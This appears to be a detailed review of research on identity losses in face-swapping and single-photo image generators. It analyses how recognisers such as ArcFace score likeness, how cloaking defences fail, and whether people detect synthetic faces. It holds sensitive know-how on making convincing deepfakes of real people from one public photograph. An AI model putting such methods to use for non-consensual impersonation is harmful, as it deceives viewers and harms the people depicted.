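The disagreement is partly about what a face swap should transfer. Kim and colleagues regard face shape as a crucial part of identity, and they consider it a strength of their system that hair colour and skin tone also moved towards the depicted person. Shiohara and colleagues call a change of hairstyle or head shape a leak. Recognition tests don't resolve the disagreement. BlendFace was slightly better than ArcFace on Labeled Faces in the Wild (99.84% against 99.78%) and slightly worse on AgeDB, a benchmark of faces at different ages (98.13% against 98.38%). Shiohara and colleagues attribute the small drops in accuracy to the removal of hair, face shape and colour, which help to verify real people.

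### Three recognisers at once

Combining several recognisers might compensate for the blind spots of each. *GaussianSwap* (Cheng, Rao and colleagues, 2026) combines three in a system that builds a three-dimensional model of the head from the base video. The model consists of many small coloured blobs attached to a mesh that follows the expressions in the video. After fitting the model to the person in the video, the system continues training with an identity loss that adds up the mismatches measured by ArcFace, FaceNet and an older recogniser, Dlib. Each swap takes six to ten hours on a high-end consumer graphics card. The finished head can speak from an audio track or copy the movements in another video, so one photograph and one base video are enough to produce new performances.

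Cheng and colleagues removed the recognisers one at a time and scored the results with BlendFace, which they had not used in training. Higher scores mean a closer match to the depicted person.

| Recognisers in the loss | Identity score by BlendFace (× 100) |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.13 |
| Without FaceNet | 81.98 |
| Without Dlib | 81.34 |
| Without ArcFace | 56.59 |

Cheng and colleagues concluded that all three recognisers are necessary, but their figures support that only for ArcFace. Removing FaceNet or Dlib worsened the score by less than one point in a test on 20 swapped heads, although it did produce visible flaws in the sample pictures, such as over-smooth skin or artefacts in the teeth. BlendFace is also a less neutral measure than it appears, since it is a retrained ArcFace and probably shares many of its biases. The paper lists the recognisers' weights as 0.9, 0.001 and 0.1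 without making clear which belongs to which, and the one weighted 0.001 could have contributed very little.

Fifteen people also watched pairs of videos and chose which one looked more like the depicted person. They preferred GaussianSwap to SimSwap in 76% of answers, and GaussianSwap also scored higher on BlendFace, with 81.5 against 59.8 on one dataset. They preferred GaussianSwap to Ghost, a swapping system from 2022, in 58% of answers. The 270 answers were spread over five such comparisons, so 58% is a lead of a few votes.

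### Cloaking a photograph

Someone who doesn't want to appear in a face swap could try cloaking their photographs, which means altering them before posting them. The change should be too faint for people to notice but large enough to move a recogniser's embedding of the photograph away from those of the person's other pictures. A swap made from the cloaked photograph should then show a different face.

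In *NullSwap*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier defences had mostly protected the wrong picture. Those defences altered the base image so that an edit of it would come out distorted. But when somebody puts a politician's face into a compromising video, the scandal harms the politician. Wang and colleagues therefore cloak the photograph of the person whose face would be used. They add that the people in the original videos may not need protection. This is too hasty, since a performer may well object to having someone else's face on her body, even if no viewer can identify her.

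NullSwap is a network that takes in a photograph x and puts out a nearly identical copy x′. Its training loss is

0.08 × cos(R(x), R(x′)) + 1.8 × pixel difference + 1.2 × LPIPS(x, x′) + 0.1 × discriminator loss

The first term in NullSwap's loss reverses the identity loss used in face swapping, so training lowers the identity score instead of raising it. The other terms keep the copy looking like the original, so the designers of a cloak, like those of a face swapper, have to balance identity against appearance.

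Swapping systems use different recognisers, and a cloak that works on only one of them would be easy to get round. Wang and colleagues therefore computed the first term with both ArcFace and FaceNet. During training, they gave more weight to the recogniser on which the cloak was improving more slowly and less to one whose loss fluctuated. They trained the cloak without a face-swapping system, which reduces the computation needed and avoids tailoring the cloak to one swapper.

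The cloaked pictures were close to the originals, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.0049, compared with 0.0200 for the best of four earlier methods. Wang and colleagues reported that the cloak misled a range of recognisers and was better than the earlier methods at stopping swappers from producing the right identity.

A cloak might not protect someone in practice, because it works by misleading a recogniser and not every swapper uses one when it makes a picture. Xu and colleagues' generator takes its features from its own encoder and needs ArcFace only during training, so a cloak made against ArcFace might not affect it. The original Deepfakes program learned each face from that person's pictures and had no identity embedding to corrupt. Developers could also train a recogniser on cloaked photographs labelled with the right names, much as Shiohara and colleagues trained theirs on composites.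 Compression can damage faint patterns like a cloak's. Saving a picture as a JPEG destroyed the hidden detail in Chu and colleagues' maps, and social networks compress most uploads. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier defence designed to withstand such compression, but their own training loss contains no term for it.

Even a cloak that always worked would protect only the pictures it was applied to. A swapper needs just one usable photograph, and most adults already have many online, some of them posted by friends, employers or newspapers. A stranger can also take a new one in the street. To be safe, a person would have to know about the technique, apply it to every new picture, persuade everyone else to do the same, and repeat the work when a new recogniser came into use. The person making the swap, who ought to ask for permission, has to do nothing. People may also come to treat leaving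 a photograph uncloaked as consent to its use.

Photo-sharing services could take over much of this burden by cloaking every portrait on upload. This would protect people who have never heard of face swapping, but it could not protect copies already in circulation. Because the cloak affects a recogniser in the same way whatever the purpose of the search, it would also interfere with uses of face recognition that people want, such as finding all the pictures of a grandchild in an album.

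## Image generators that need one photograph of a person

A face swap needs a base image to supply the scene. Newer generators make the whole picture from a written prompt, such as "this woman as a medieval knight", and one photograph of the depicted person. Most of them are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to a real picture and have a network predict the noise. The training loss is

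‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, C)‖

where ε is the noise, ε_θ is the network's prediction of it, xₜ is the noisy picture, t records how far the noising has gone, and C contains the prompt and any other instructions. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step, usually over a few dozen steps. To save computation, most models work on latents, which are compressed versions of pictures, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

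### Why an identity loss is awkward here

SimSwap's generator produces a finished face in one pass, so a recogniser can score it straight away. A diffusion model in training only predicts the noise in a noisy latent, which a recogniser trained on clean photographs can't score. Running all the denoising steps would produce a clean picture, but the gradient would then have to pass back through the decoder and every step, and all the intermediate results would have to stay in memory.

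A common shortcut is to estimate the clean picture in a single step and compute the loss on that estimate. Yu, Mallick and colleagues (2025) did this in *Gen-AFFECT*, a system that draws avatars with 135 kinds of expression, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did it in *PSTF-AttControl*, which lets the user gradually adjust a person's smile, age and other attributes. The estimate is poor when the latent is mostly noise, because it is then close to an average of all the faces that would fit. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *PuLID*, objected that a recogniser scores such flawed pictures inaccurately. Applying the loss only at the less noisy steps avoids the worst estimates, but it leaves the early steps without guidance.

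Tu, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *StableAnimator*, left the identity loss out of training altogether. Their system animates a photograph of a person to follow a sequence of body poses. Its decoder processes frames jointly, and storing the decoder's intermediate results for the gradient would have taken more memory than they could afford. They gave extra weight to the face region instead:

‖(z − ẑ) ⊙ (1 + M)‖²

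Here z is the true latent, ẑ is the model's version, and the mask M is 1 on the face and 0 elsewhere. The mask doubles each error on the face before it is squared, so those errors count four times as much. On 100 videos from the internet, the average identity score between the frames and the original photograph was 0.805 with the mask and 0.639 without it.

Tu and colleagues did use an identity loss later, when generating video. At each denoising step, the program estimates the clean frames, decodes them, measures their ArcFace mismatch with the photograph, and adjusts the estimate ten times to reduce the mismatch, without changing the network's weights. When they left this out, the identity score, also computed with ArcFace, fell only from 0.805 to 0.782. Some earlier animation systems ran a face-swapping program over the finished video. In Tu and colleagues' test, that gave almost the same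 identity score, 0.798, but less natural video.

### The embedding as an input

StableAnimator, like SimSwap, feeds the photograph's ArcFace embedding into the network to specify whose face to generate. A system meant for anybody's face needs such an input even if it is trained with an identity loss, because the loss operates only during training and the finished generator still requires information about whom to depict. But the input alone doesn't penalize the network for ignoring it, so some systems use an identity loss as well.

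In Tu and colleagues' tests on an older animation model, MagicAnimate, most of the identity match came from giving the model a face embedding as input, rather than from adjusting the frames against ArcFace during generation. The embedding alone gave an identity score of 0.775, the adjustment alone gave 0.480, and the two together gave 0.798.

IP-Adapter introduced a popular way of adding such an input to an existing text-to-image model. In these models, each location in the picture computes a query Q, compares it with keys K computed from the words of the prompt, and takes in a weighted mixture of the words' values V. This is called cross-attention. IP-Adapter adds a second set of keys and values computed from a picture:

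Attention(Q, K_text, V_text) + λ × Attention(Q, K_face, V_face)

The number λ sets how strongly the picture influences the result. The original IP-Adapter encoded the picture with CLIP, a general-purpose network, and the later IP-Adapter-FaceID uses a face recogniser. InstantID adds a further network that receives the positions of facial landmarks, such as the eyes and mouth. Arc2Face generates photographs of a face from its ArcFace embedding, so a stored embedding may be enough to rebuild a recognisable face.

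### PuLID

Guo and colleagues at ByteDance wanted to use identity features as an input and also to train with an accurate identity loss. They started from SDXL, a large text-to-image model, and fed it features from a face recogniser and from CLIP. They froze SDXL and trained only the added layers, on 1.5 million pictures of people.

To deal with the noise problem, they added a second training branch that uses SDXL-Lightning, a version of the model that needs only four denoising steps. The branch starts from pure noise and uses the depicted person's features and a fixed portrait prompt to produce a clean picture. A frozen ArcFace compares that picture with the reference photograph, and the loss is the usual 1 − cos(R(x), R(y)). Sending the gradient back through all four steps took 63 gigabytes of graphics memory. With ordinary sampling, which needs about 30 steps, sending it back through just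 the last three took 80 gigabytes, and four exceeded the available memory.

An accurate identity loss made another problem worse. Adding a face to the model also changed the background, lighting and style, and the model followed the prompt less closely. Guo and colleagues therefore generate a picture twice from the same prompt and the same starting noise, once with the face features and once without, and penalise the differences inside the network. This alignment loss has two parts:

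0.6 × ‖softmax(K Q_fᵀ / √d) Q_f − softmax(K Qᵀ / √d) Q‖₂ + 0.1 × ‖Q_f − Q‖₂

Q holds the network's features at each location in the run without the face, and Q_f holds them in the run with the face. K represents the words of the prompt, and d is the length of each feature vector. The first part gathers the features that respond to each word and compares them between the two runs, so "castle" should have the same effect with or without the face. The second part compares the features location by location to protect the layout, and has a low weight because a higher one reduced the likeness.

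The table gives the results for 120 portraits. Guo and colleagues computed the identity scores with CurricularFace, a recogniser they had not used in training. They used CLIP for the last two columns, which measure how well each picture fits the prompt and how closely it resembles the one the model would have made without being given the face.

| Training | Identity score | Fit to prompt | Similarity to picture without the face |
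|---|---|---|---|
| No identity loss | 0.561 | 29.06 | 0.736 |
| Identity loss on a one-step estimate | 0.652 | 27.05 | 0.683 |
| Identity loss on the four-step picture | 0.761 | 24.91 | 0.624 |
| Four-step identity loss and alignment loss | 0.733 | 31.31 | 0.812 |

The four-step loss raised the identity score by 0.20, about twice as much as the one-step version, but it also damaged the rest of the picture more. The alignment loss lowered the identity score by 0.03 and more than repaired that damage. On a second set of 50 portraits, it lowered the identity score by 0.05.

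InstantID scored 0.725 on the 120 portraits, so PuLID's advantage in likeness there was negligible. It was larger on the second set, at 0.659 against 0.614. PuLID had a clearer advantage in leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, with a similarity of 0.812 against InstantID's 0.680. Guo and colleagues also acknowledged that the accurate identity loss made some faces blurry. They compared this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. The alignment loss largely corrected the blurring.

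### Pasted-in faces

An image generator, like Shen and colleagues' video model, can raise its identity score by copying the reference photograph, including its expression, angle and light. *WithAnyone* (2025) calls this "copy-paste" and attributes it to the shortage of datasets with several pictures of each person. Without such datasets, engineers usually crop the reference face from the same picture the model must reconstruct. Copying everything therefore works best in training, and fails only when a user asks for something different, such as the person laughing or in profile. *WithAnyone* instead trains its model on different photographs of the same person, with an identity loss designed for such pairs.

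The usual identity score can't detect copying, because an exact copy of the reference photograph gets the highest possible score. *AnyPhoto* (2026) therefore mainly compares the output with a second real photograph showing the person as the prompt describes. It separately measures whether the output is closer to the reference than to the second photograph.

If photographs lie 28 degrees from their person's centre, as in Deng and colleagues' figures for ArcFace, and do so in unrelated directions, two photographs of the same person have a cosine similarity of about 0.78, the square of cos 28°. An output that scored 0.95 against the reference would match it more closely than another genuine photograph would, which suggests that the generator copied the reference rather than produced a better likeness.

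Li and Chu (2025) found in *EditIDv2* that a version of PuLID built on FLUX, a newer image model, produced faces that looked pasted in. They fine-tuned it on about 3,000 pictures of a small number of people, each shown in many poses and kinds of light, and tested the original and fine-tuned versions on long, complicated prompts. Higher values in the pose and expression rows mean more variety.

| Measure | PuLID on FLUX | EditIDv2 |
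|---|---|---|
| Identity score | 0.735 | 0.659 |
| Turning the head left or right | 9.3 | 18.2 |
| Tilting it up or down | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Variety of expression | 0.562 | 0.611 |

Li and Chu considered the lower identity score an acceptable trade-off. The fine-tuning still included an identity loss, so the loss does not by itself force a generator to copy. Li and Chu thought sample pictures from a version trained without the loss looked stiffer and less like the person. The varied photographs of each person may therefore have mattered more than any weakening of the identity loss.

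A generated face can look pasted in from a photograph and still not match the person well. In *Inject Where It Matters*, Li and Ye (2026) prompted several systems for a Renaissance oil painting of a person. The SDXL version of PuLID produced a background with the dark tones and brushwork of a classical painting, but the face kept the shine and pores of a photograph. That version's identity score averaged only 0.399 over 100 people and 41 prompts.

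Li and Ye's system, SpatialID, painted the face as well and had an average identity score of 0.533. It also fitted the prompts better, at 0.281 against 0.248. It needs no training. It multiplies PuLID's face signal by a mask that is strong where the network responds most to the face features, and weak on clothes and background. The mask explains why armour no longer takes on the colour of skin, another fault they saw in PuLID's pictures. It explains the painted face less convincingly, because it leaves the signal there near full strength.

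Li and Ye judged the oil-painting result themselves, using pictures from a single prompt, while the scores are averages over all the prompts. SpatialID also runs on FLUX, so part of its advantage over the SDXL version may come from the newer model. In a smaller test with 25 pictures per setting, the identity score was 0.687 for PuLID without the mask and 0.521 for SpatialID. A looser mask raised the identity score to 0.667 and kept most of the improvement in fit to the prompt.

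Face features can also dominate the composition. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed in *BeyondFacial* that adding these features to a prompt for a full-body scene, with the same starting noise, turned the picture into a close-up of the face. PuLID's identity score was 0.571 in their comparison, 0.733 in Guo and colleagues' test and 0.210 in Yu and colleagues' test of facial expressions. A system's score can vary widely depending on the prompts, the recogniser and the version.

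### The identity score as a reward

In 2025, some groups began to present the identity score as a reward for reinforcement learning, in which training reinforces whichever of a model's own outputs score well. *UMO* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to fine-tune two existing generators, UNO and OmniGen2. With one person in the picture, the reward is cos(R(x), R(y)), and training minimises its negative. This is the identity loss without the constant 1, so the gradient is identical.

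The main change is that the recogniser scores pictures the model generates from pure noise, as it would for a user, rather than from a real photograph with noise added. PuLID's four-step branch already worked this way in 2024. To save memory, Cheng and colleagues send the gradient back through only one of UNO's 25 denoising steps, picked at random from the last ten.

Their reward also covers several people at once. The program computes the identity score between every reference photograph and every face in the output, then picks the pairing with the highest total. Scores within the chosen pairs raise the reward, and all the others lower it. Suppose the output should show Anna and Berta. If the two faces score 0.6 and 0.7 with the right person and 0.2 and 0.3 with the wrong one, the reward is (0.6 + 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.3) / 4 = 0.2. If the two faces look alike and each scores 0.45 with both women,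 the reward is 0.

In Li and Ye's comparison, UNO scored 0.105 for identity and UMO scored 0.397, but UMO fit the prompt slightly less well (0.259, against 0.267 for UNO). If they tested the UMO version built on UNO, the reward greatly improved identity preservation in a generator that had hardly preserved faces.

Shen and colleagues compared ways of training the video model Wan 2.2 to preserve a person's identity. Their reward method, which starts from noise and sends the gradient of the face recogniser ArcFace back through the last four denoising steps, reached a face similarity of 0.694. Ordinary fine-tuning with an added identity loss reached 0.639. Two other reinforcement-learning methods, which learn by comparing outputs and don't use ArcFace's gradient, reached 0.628 and 0.633. The fine-tuning took only 100 training steps.

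The penalty on drift had to be much heavier than the reward. Shen and colleagues chose a penalty weight ten times the reward's, at which 10% of videos were rigid. With equal weights, similarity rose to 0.722, but 52% of videos were rigid. At a hundred times the reward's weight, 9% were rigid, and similarity fell to 0.637, about what ordinary fine-tuning had achieved.

Cheng and colleagues thought that some closed commercial models might preserve identity better than the open ones. The training objectives of most commercial image editors are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a good likeness comes from an identity loss, a reward or more photographs of each person.

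### One public photograph

Earlier ways of adding a person to a text-to-image model, such as DreamBooth, retrained part of the model on several photographs of that person. According to Guo and colleagues, this took tens of minutes for each new person. Anyone who wanted pictures of a colleague had to collect the photographs and learn to run the training. IP-Adapter, InstantID and PuLID are trained once, in advance, and then need only one photograph of a new person, such as a portrait from a company website.

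SimSwap also needed only one photograph, but its user had to find a base image with the right scene. With a text-to-image generator, the user can describe a scene that nobody has photographed. StableAnimator can then make the person in a picture move. Liu and colleagues demonstrated their system on the faces of Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, two prominent computer scientists, but one online picture of a private person would be enough for it to do the same to them.

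Cloaking may protect people less against these generators than against face swaps. PuLID takes features from CLIP as well as from a face recogniser, so if a cloak is designed only to disrupt face recognition, the generator could still get some of the person's appearance through CLIP.

Tu and colleagues acknowledged that people could use StableAnimator to make misleading content for social media, and recommended software that detects sensitive content. Such software may catch nudity or violence, but it would not flag a picture of a woman at a political rally she never attended.

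## A 2026 test in which the recogniser and human raters disagreed

Developers of face-swapping systems usually rank them by identity score, although they have known about the score's weaknesses for years. *FaceShifter* (2019) measured identity with a different recogniser from the one used in training, and also had people choose the swap that looked most like the depicted person. Kim and colleagues marked ArcFace scores as not comparable for a system that had trained on ArcFace.

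In *MYSTIQUE*, Cheng, Hyde and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of swaps with a recogniser and with human raters, and got opposite results for InSwapper, a public face-swapping program. (This is a different team from those behind GaussianSwap and UMO, whose first authors are also named Cheng.) MYSTIQUE is their system, built with Netflix for film work such as putting an actor's face on a stunt double. It takes the identity from up to 24 photographs of the actor and everything else from a base image. The first stage of its training includes an identity loss computed with the recogniser AdaFace, so Cheng and colleagues took their main scores from ArcFace, a recogniser that none of their losses uses.

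### Photographs, raters and rendered faces

The test used 240 people from a public photograph collection. The swapping systems could use 24 photographs of each person, and Cheng and colleagues kept another 24 for scoring, avoiding near-duplicates of the first set. Each person was paired with a base image of somebody else. In 60 pairs, the two people had the same sex and ethnicity and were close in age. In each of three further groups of 60, they differed in one of these respects. A swap's identity score is its average ArcFace similarity to the 24 scoring photographs. A real photograph of the right person averages 0.677, and a photograph of somebody else averages 0.011.

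Forty-two raters made 1,726 comparisons between MYSTIQUE and eight earlier systems. In each trial, a rater saw three photographs of the depicted person, along with the base image and two unlabelled swaps, one of them by MYSTIQUE. The rater chose which swap looked more like the person and which looked more realistic, and could not call a tie. Some trials used photographs of celebrities from Wikimedia Commons. Cheng and colleagues intend MYSTIQUE for productions that have the depicted person's consent, but they mention the photographs' licences without saying whether they asked the celebrities for consent.

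Cheng and colleagues measured face shape using 29 computer-generated characters in 348 pairs. The software that drew the base image could also draw the depicted character with the same pose, expression and lighting, so they had a correct image to compare with each swap.

MYSTIQUE's identity score was 0.601. The table lists the eight other systems from highest to lowest score, with the share of trials in which raters preferred MYSTIQUE.

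| System | Identity score | Preferred MYSTIQUE for likeness | Preferred MYSTIQUE for realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | 0.715 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| DreamID-V | 0.550 | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| GHOST | 0.548 | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| HifiFace | 0.528 | 100% | 100% |
| Face-Adapter | 0.501 | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| SimSwap | 0.500 | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| BlendFace | 0.487 | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| FaceDancer | 0.394 | 80.7% | 62.1% |

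ArcFace scored InSwapper's fakes as better matches for the depicted people than real photographs of them. But in 98% of the trials against InSwapper, raters thought MYSTIQUE's swaps looked more like the person. The likeness column does not rise steadily down the table, as it would if the identity score tracked likeness. Raters chose FaceDancer, which had the lowest identity score, about one time in five. They never compared the eight systems with each other, so the table ranks them for likeness only indirectly.

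### How a fake can outscore a real photograph

Averaging is part of the explanation. InSwapper normally works from one photograph, which gave it a score of 0.606. Cheng and colleagues instead gave it the average embedding of all 24 photographs, which raised its score to 0.715. They did the same for the other systems that take a single face embedding.

Averaging cancels out much of what is specific to each photograph, such as its light or angle. If photographs of a woman have an average similarity of 0.677 to each other and differ from the centre of her embeddings in unrelated directions, their similarity to the centre is the square root of 0.677, about 0.82. A fake could therefore score well above a real photograph just by being nearer the centre, without looking any more like her. Cheng and colleagues left InSwapper's score out of their ranking for a similar reason. They thought any score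 above a real photograph's reflected the recogniser rather than the resemblance.

InSwapper also had an advantage because its own recogniser resembles the one used to score it. According to instructions from its developer, InsightFace, the program takes the identity embedding from a recogniser in the buffalo_l package. That recogniser has the same design as the ArcFace network in the test but different training data. When Cheng and colleagues compared 141 photographs with both networks, the two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.98. A face that scores high on one network will therefore usually score high on the other. On FaceNet, which differs more in design, InSwapper scored 0.706, below the 0.736 for real photographs.

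InSwapper may also have been trained with an identity loss, but this is an inference. According to *ReSwapper*, a project that tries to rebuild the program, InsightFace has released no information about its loss functions. The project's list of likely components, drawn from papers on face swapping and related subjects, includes an identity loss.

*LAFR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tested what happens when the same recogniser guides the training and scores the result. The system restores blurred, noisy or compressed photographs of faces. Restoration is easier to check than face swapping because the original sharp photograph is available for comparison. The identity loss is normally computed with CLIP, a general-purpose image network. The test replaced CLIP with ArcFace and kept everything else the same. Lower is better for all three measures in the table.

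| Network in the identity loss | ArcFace error | Error in positions of facial landmarks | Unnaturalness of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.45 | 2.750 | 4.716 |
| ArcFace | 38.42 | 2.895 | 5.184 |

With ArcFace in the loss, the restored faces scored better on ArcFace and worse on every other measure. Their eyes, noses and mouths were further from the right positions than in a version with neither an identity loss nor a separate loss for facial structure, which had a landmark error of 2.841. The differences are small, but retraining the normal version on three random sets of photographs changed the landmark error by only about 0.02. Li and colleagues attribute the result to ArcFace learning to ignore changes in light, pose and texture, which don't alter who a person is but which a restored photograph has to get right.

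Li and colleagues call the misleading improvement "metric leakage" and therefore use ArcFace only for testing. This puts their system, LAFR, at a disadvantage against competitors that train on it. GFPGAN, an older restoration program tuned with an ArcFace loss, had an average similarity to the true photographs of 0.722, against 0.686 for LAFR. But its landmark error was also higher, at 4.085 against 2.750. Keeping ArcFace out of training makes the test fairer, but it doesn't make ArcFace a measure of likeness, and Li and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the faces.

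MYSTIQUE shows no obvious benefit of this kind from training with AdaFace. Its scores were 87% of a real photograph's on AdaFace, 89% on ArcFace and 88% on FaceNet.

### Jawlines, hair and moles

Cheng and colleagues also found that InSwapper largely keeps the face shape of the person being replaced. *FlowFace* (2023) had pointed out that the outline of a face carries identity, but that most swapping systems mainly transfer the features inside it.

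The leak measures how far the jawline in a swap follows the jawline in the base image, where 0 means the base image's jaw has no influence. InSwapper's leak was 0.81 and MYSTIQUE's was 0.34. If the jaw in one base image is ten pixels further out than in another, InSwapper moves the output's jaw about eight pixels further out, even though both swaps depict the same person.

The contour distance measures how far the jawline in the swap lies from the correct one, in units of half the distance between the eyes. It was 0.116 for InSwapper and 0.083 for MYSTIQUE. The unswapped base image scored 0.128, so InSwapper had barely moved the jaw towards the right shape. On a face with eyes 62 millimetres apart, the difference between the two systems would be about one millimetre. The difference was larger for the third of pairs whose jawlines differed most, where InSwapper scored 0.191 and MYSTIQUE 0.099.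 For the third with the most similar jawlines, InSwapper was slightly more accurate.

The leak occurs because such systems usually train with a base image and photographs of the same person, so copying the jaw from the base image gives the right answer. Cheng and colleagues discouraged this by distorting the face shape in one of the system's inputs, sometimes replacing the person in it, and hiding most of the base image behind random blocks. These changes lowered the contour distance from 0.124 to 0.081, but raised the identity score only from 0.599 to 0.616. Without these changes, using 24 photographs instead of one raised the identity score from 0.470 to 0.599, but the contour distance stayed almost the same (0.125 and 0.124).

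A system can therefore correct a person's jawline with little effect on the identity score, or raise the score without correcting the jawline. An identity loss also does little to make a generator change the jaw.

Hair, by contrast, affects the score when it shouldn't. MYSTIQUE normally keeps the hair from the base image. When Cheng and colleagues had it draw new hair as well, the identity score rose from 0.601 to 0.638, while the contour distance barely changed. The system's identity input leaves out hair, so the system couldn't have copied the depicted person's hairstyle. Removing the other person's hair was apparently enough to raise the score, which fits the bias towards hairstyles that Shiohara and colleagues found in ArcFace.

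Recognisers can also miss small marks that a friend would look for. Cheng and colleagues picked three people with a mole on the cheek, a gap between the front teeth or dimples. InSwapper reproduced the dimples when it had 24 photographs, but never the mole or the gap. MYSTIQUE showed all three details, yet InSwapper still got higher identity scores for these people.

In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) provide independent evidence that recognisers measure likeness poorly. They showed 78 people an original face with two edited versions and asked which version was more similar to it. They trained a new measure on most of the answers and tested it on the rest, where it matched people's choices 87% of the time. ArcFace matched them about 12 percentage points less often and FaceNet about 17 points less often. ArcFace did no better than the perceptual measure LPIPS. The new measure had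 the advantage of training on the same kind of question, but that doesn't affect the comparison between ArcFace and LPIPS.

However, their results cast some doubt on whether the jawline was the main reason for the raters' preference. When people judged faces from their own ethnic group, the most influential features were hair length, the ratio of the face's height to its width, and forehead height. Jaw width had about a tenth of the influence of the height-to-width ratio, though these weights depend partly on how strongly each feature was edited. Cheng and colleagues' second measure of face shape, based on three-dimensional reconstructions, responds mainly to such proportions. InSwapper did nearly as well on it as MYSTIQUE, with errors of 1.48 and 1.35 respectively, while the unaltered base image had an error of 3.49. No raters judged the computer-generated faces, so the link between the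 leak and the 98% is plausible but was not measured.

### Whether raters were judging likeness

Realism may also explain the disagreement. InSwapper's faces have half the width and height in pixels of MYSTIQUE's, and raters also preferred MYSTIQUE for realism in 98% of trials. Across the whole study, which included four other face-swapping systems and two commercial image models, raters gave the same answer for likeness and realism 87% of the time. They chose MYSTIQUE for likeness in 95% of trials where they found its picture more realistic, but in only 43% of trials where they found the other picture more realistic.

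A blurred face may hide the features that make it a good likeness, or raters who prefer one picture may choose it for both likeness and realism. Telling these explanations apart would require swaps of equal sharpness, which the study lacks. The results for FaceDancer suggest that realism doesn't fully explain the likeness choices, because raters preferred MYSTIQUE for likeness much more often than for realism.

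The results for the commercial models, which are in the supplement, make the influence of realism harder to dismiss. Cheng and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image a written prompt to swap the faces. The prompt listed the features to reproduce and didn't mention permission. GPT-Image returned a picture for 224 of the 240 pairs, and Gemini returned one for all of them.

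| Measure | MYSTIQUE | GPT-Image | Gemini 3 Pro Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the depicted person | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| Identity score | 0.601 | 0.414 | 0.371 |
| Jawline leak | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Contour distance | 0.083 | 0.127 | 0.103 |
| Chosen over MYSTIQUE for likeness | – | 62.6% | 39.4% |
| Chosen over MYSTIQUE for realism | – | 85.0% | 60.8% |

Raters chose GPT-Image's faces over MYSTIQUE's for likeness, even though GPT-Image had a low identity score from the recogniser and its jawlines were about as inaccurate as those of the unaltered base images. The realism votes would have predicted this result, but the identity score and jawline accuracy would not. The paper's headline claim that raters preferred MYSTIQUE to every compared method leaves out the two commercial models.

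Cheng and colleagues were also testing their own system, MYSTIQUE, which produced one of the two pictures in every trial. They corrected by hand the mask that marks the region to redraw in 21 of its 240 swaps, but ran the other systems with default settings. The corrections changed MYSTIQUE's identity score by no more than 0.004. Such choices could hardly explain a 98% preference over InSwapper, but they could matter in a closer comparison, such as the one with Gemini.

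Agreement between raters was modest. When two raters judged the same pair of swaps, they made the same choice for likeness 82.0% of the time. Because most answers favoured MYSTIQUE, they would have agreed 72.6% of the time by chance. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance is

κ = (82.0 − 72.6) / (100 − 72.6) = 0.34

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. One-sided answers leave little room for agreement beyond chance, so the low figure doesn't mean that the raters were guessing. Each of the 30 raters in the first round preferred MYSTIQUE in at least 75% of their trials.

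A preference between two fakes is also weak evidence of how good the better one is. MYSTIQUE made the skin lighter than in the base image in 88% of pairs, and the error relative to the depicted person's own skin was largest for people with dark skin. A rater who noticed this, or who thought neither face looked like the woman in the photographs, still had to choose one. The 98% therefore doesn't show that anyone would have taken MYSTIQUE's picture for a real photograph of her. Testing that would require asking people whether a picture is genuine or whom it shows.

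## Whether people and face-verification systems accept the result

Identity losses arguably help impersonators by making a fake look more like the person it is supposed to show. To deceive anyone, a fake must also look like a real photograph or video and appear in a setting where people would expect that person. Discriminators and large training sets make it look real, and the impersonator provides the setting, perhaps with a hijacked account or an urgent story. If the picture is already realistic and the story believable, a better likeness should fool more people.

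This argument could fail in two ways. InSwapper's results suggest that a higher identity score may not make a face look more like the person to a human viewer. A better likeness may also make no difference to someone who barely looks at the picture or has never met the person.

The most direct test would be to train one generator twice, with and without an identity loss, and show the results to people who know the person depicted. Nobody appears to have published this test. Shiri and colleagues did not show their raters a version without the loss, and Tarollo and colleagues added the loss and an embedding input together. So the claim that the loss itself makes a fake more deceptive is inferred from studies that each cover only part of the argument.

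### Synthetic pictures of familiar faces

The best evidence on whether people accept fakes of someone they know comes from *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025, *Cognitive Research: Principles and Implications*). The researchers gave ChatGPT, which used the image generator DALL·E, a real photograph of each of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. ChatGPT refused to depict a few people, including Tom Hanks, and the researchers replaced them.

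The researchers then adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each synthetic picture to resemble the real photograph, and cropped both to the head and neck, but did not retouch the faces. Each of 115 online participants judged 50 real and 50 synthetic pictures, never both versions of the same celebrity. For each picture, participants were told the celebrity's name and asked whether the picture was a real photograph or computer-generated. They then rated their familiarity with the celebrity's face from 1 to 7.

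Participants correctly judged whether a photograph was real or synthetic 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. After allowing for differences between participants and between celebrities, the researchers estimated that participants accepted 70% of the real photographs and 68% of the synthetic ones as real.

Kramer and colleagues ran three other experiments with new participants. One used fictional people, and the other two showed three pictures of a celebrity side by side. The last column of the table comes from the statistical model.

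| Task | Participants | Correct answers | Expected from guessing | Synthetic pictures detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one picture of an unknown or fictional person | 110 | 43% | 50% | 20% |
| Judge one picture of a celebrity | 115 | 52% | 50% | 32% |
| Judge a picture between two labelled real photographs | 127 | 58% | 50% | 56% |
| Find the synthetic picture among three, or answer "all real" | 120 | 41% | 25% | 26% |

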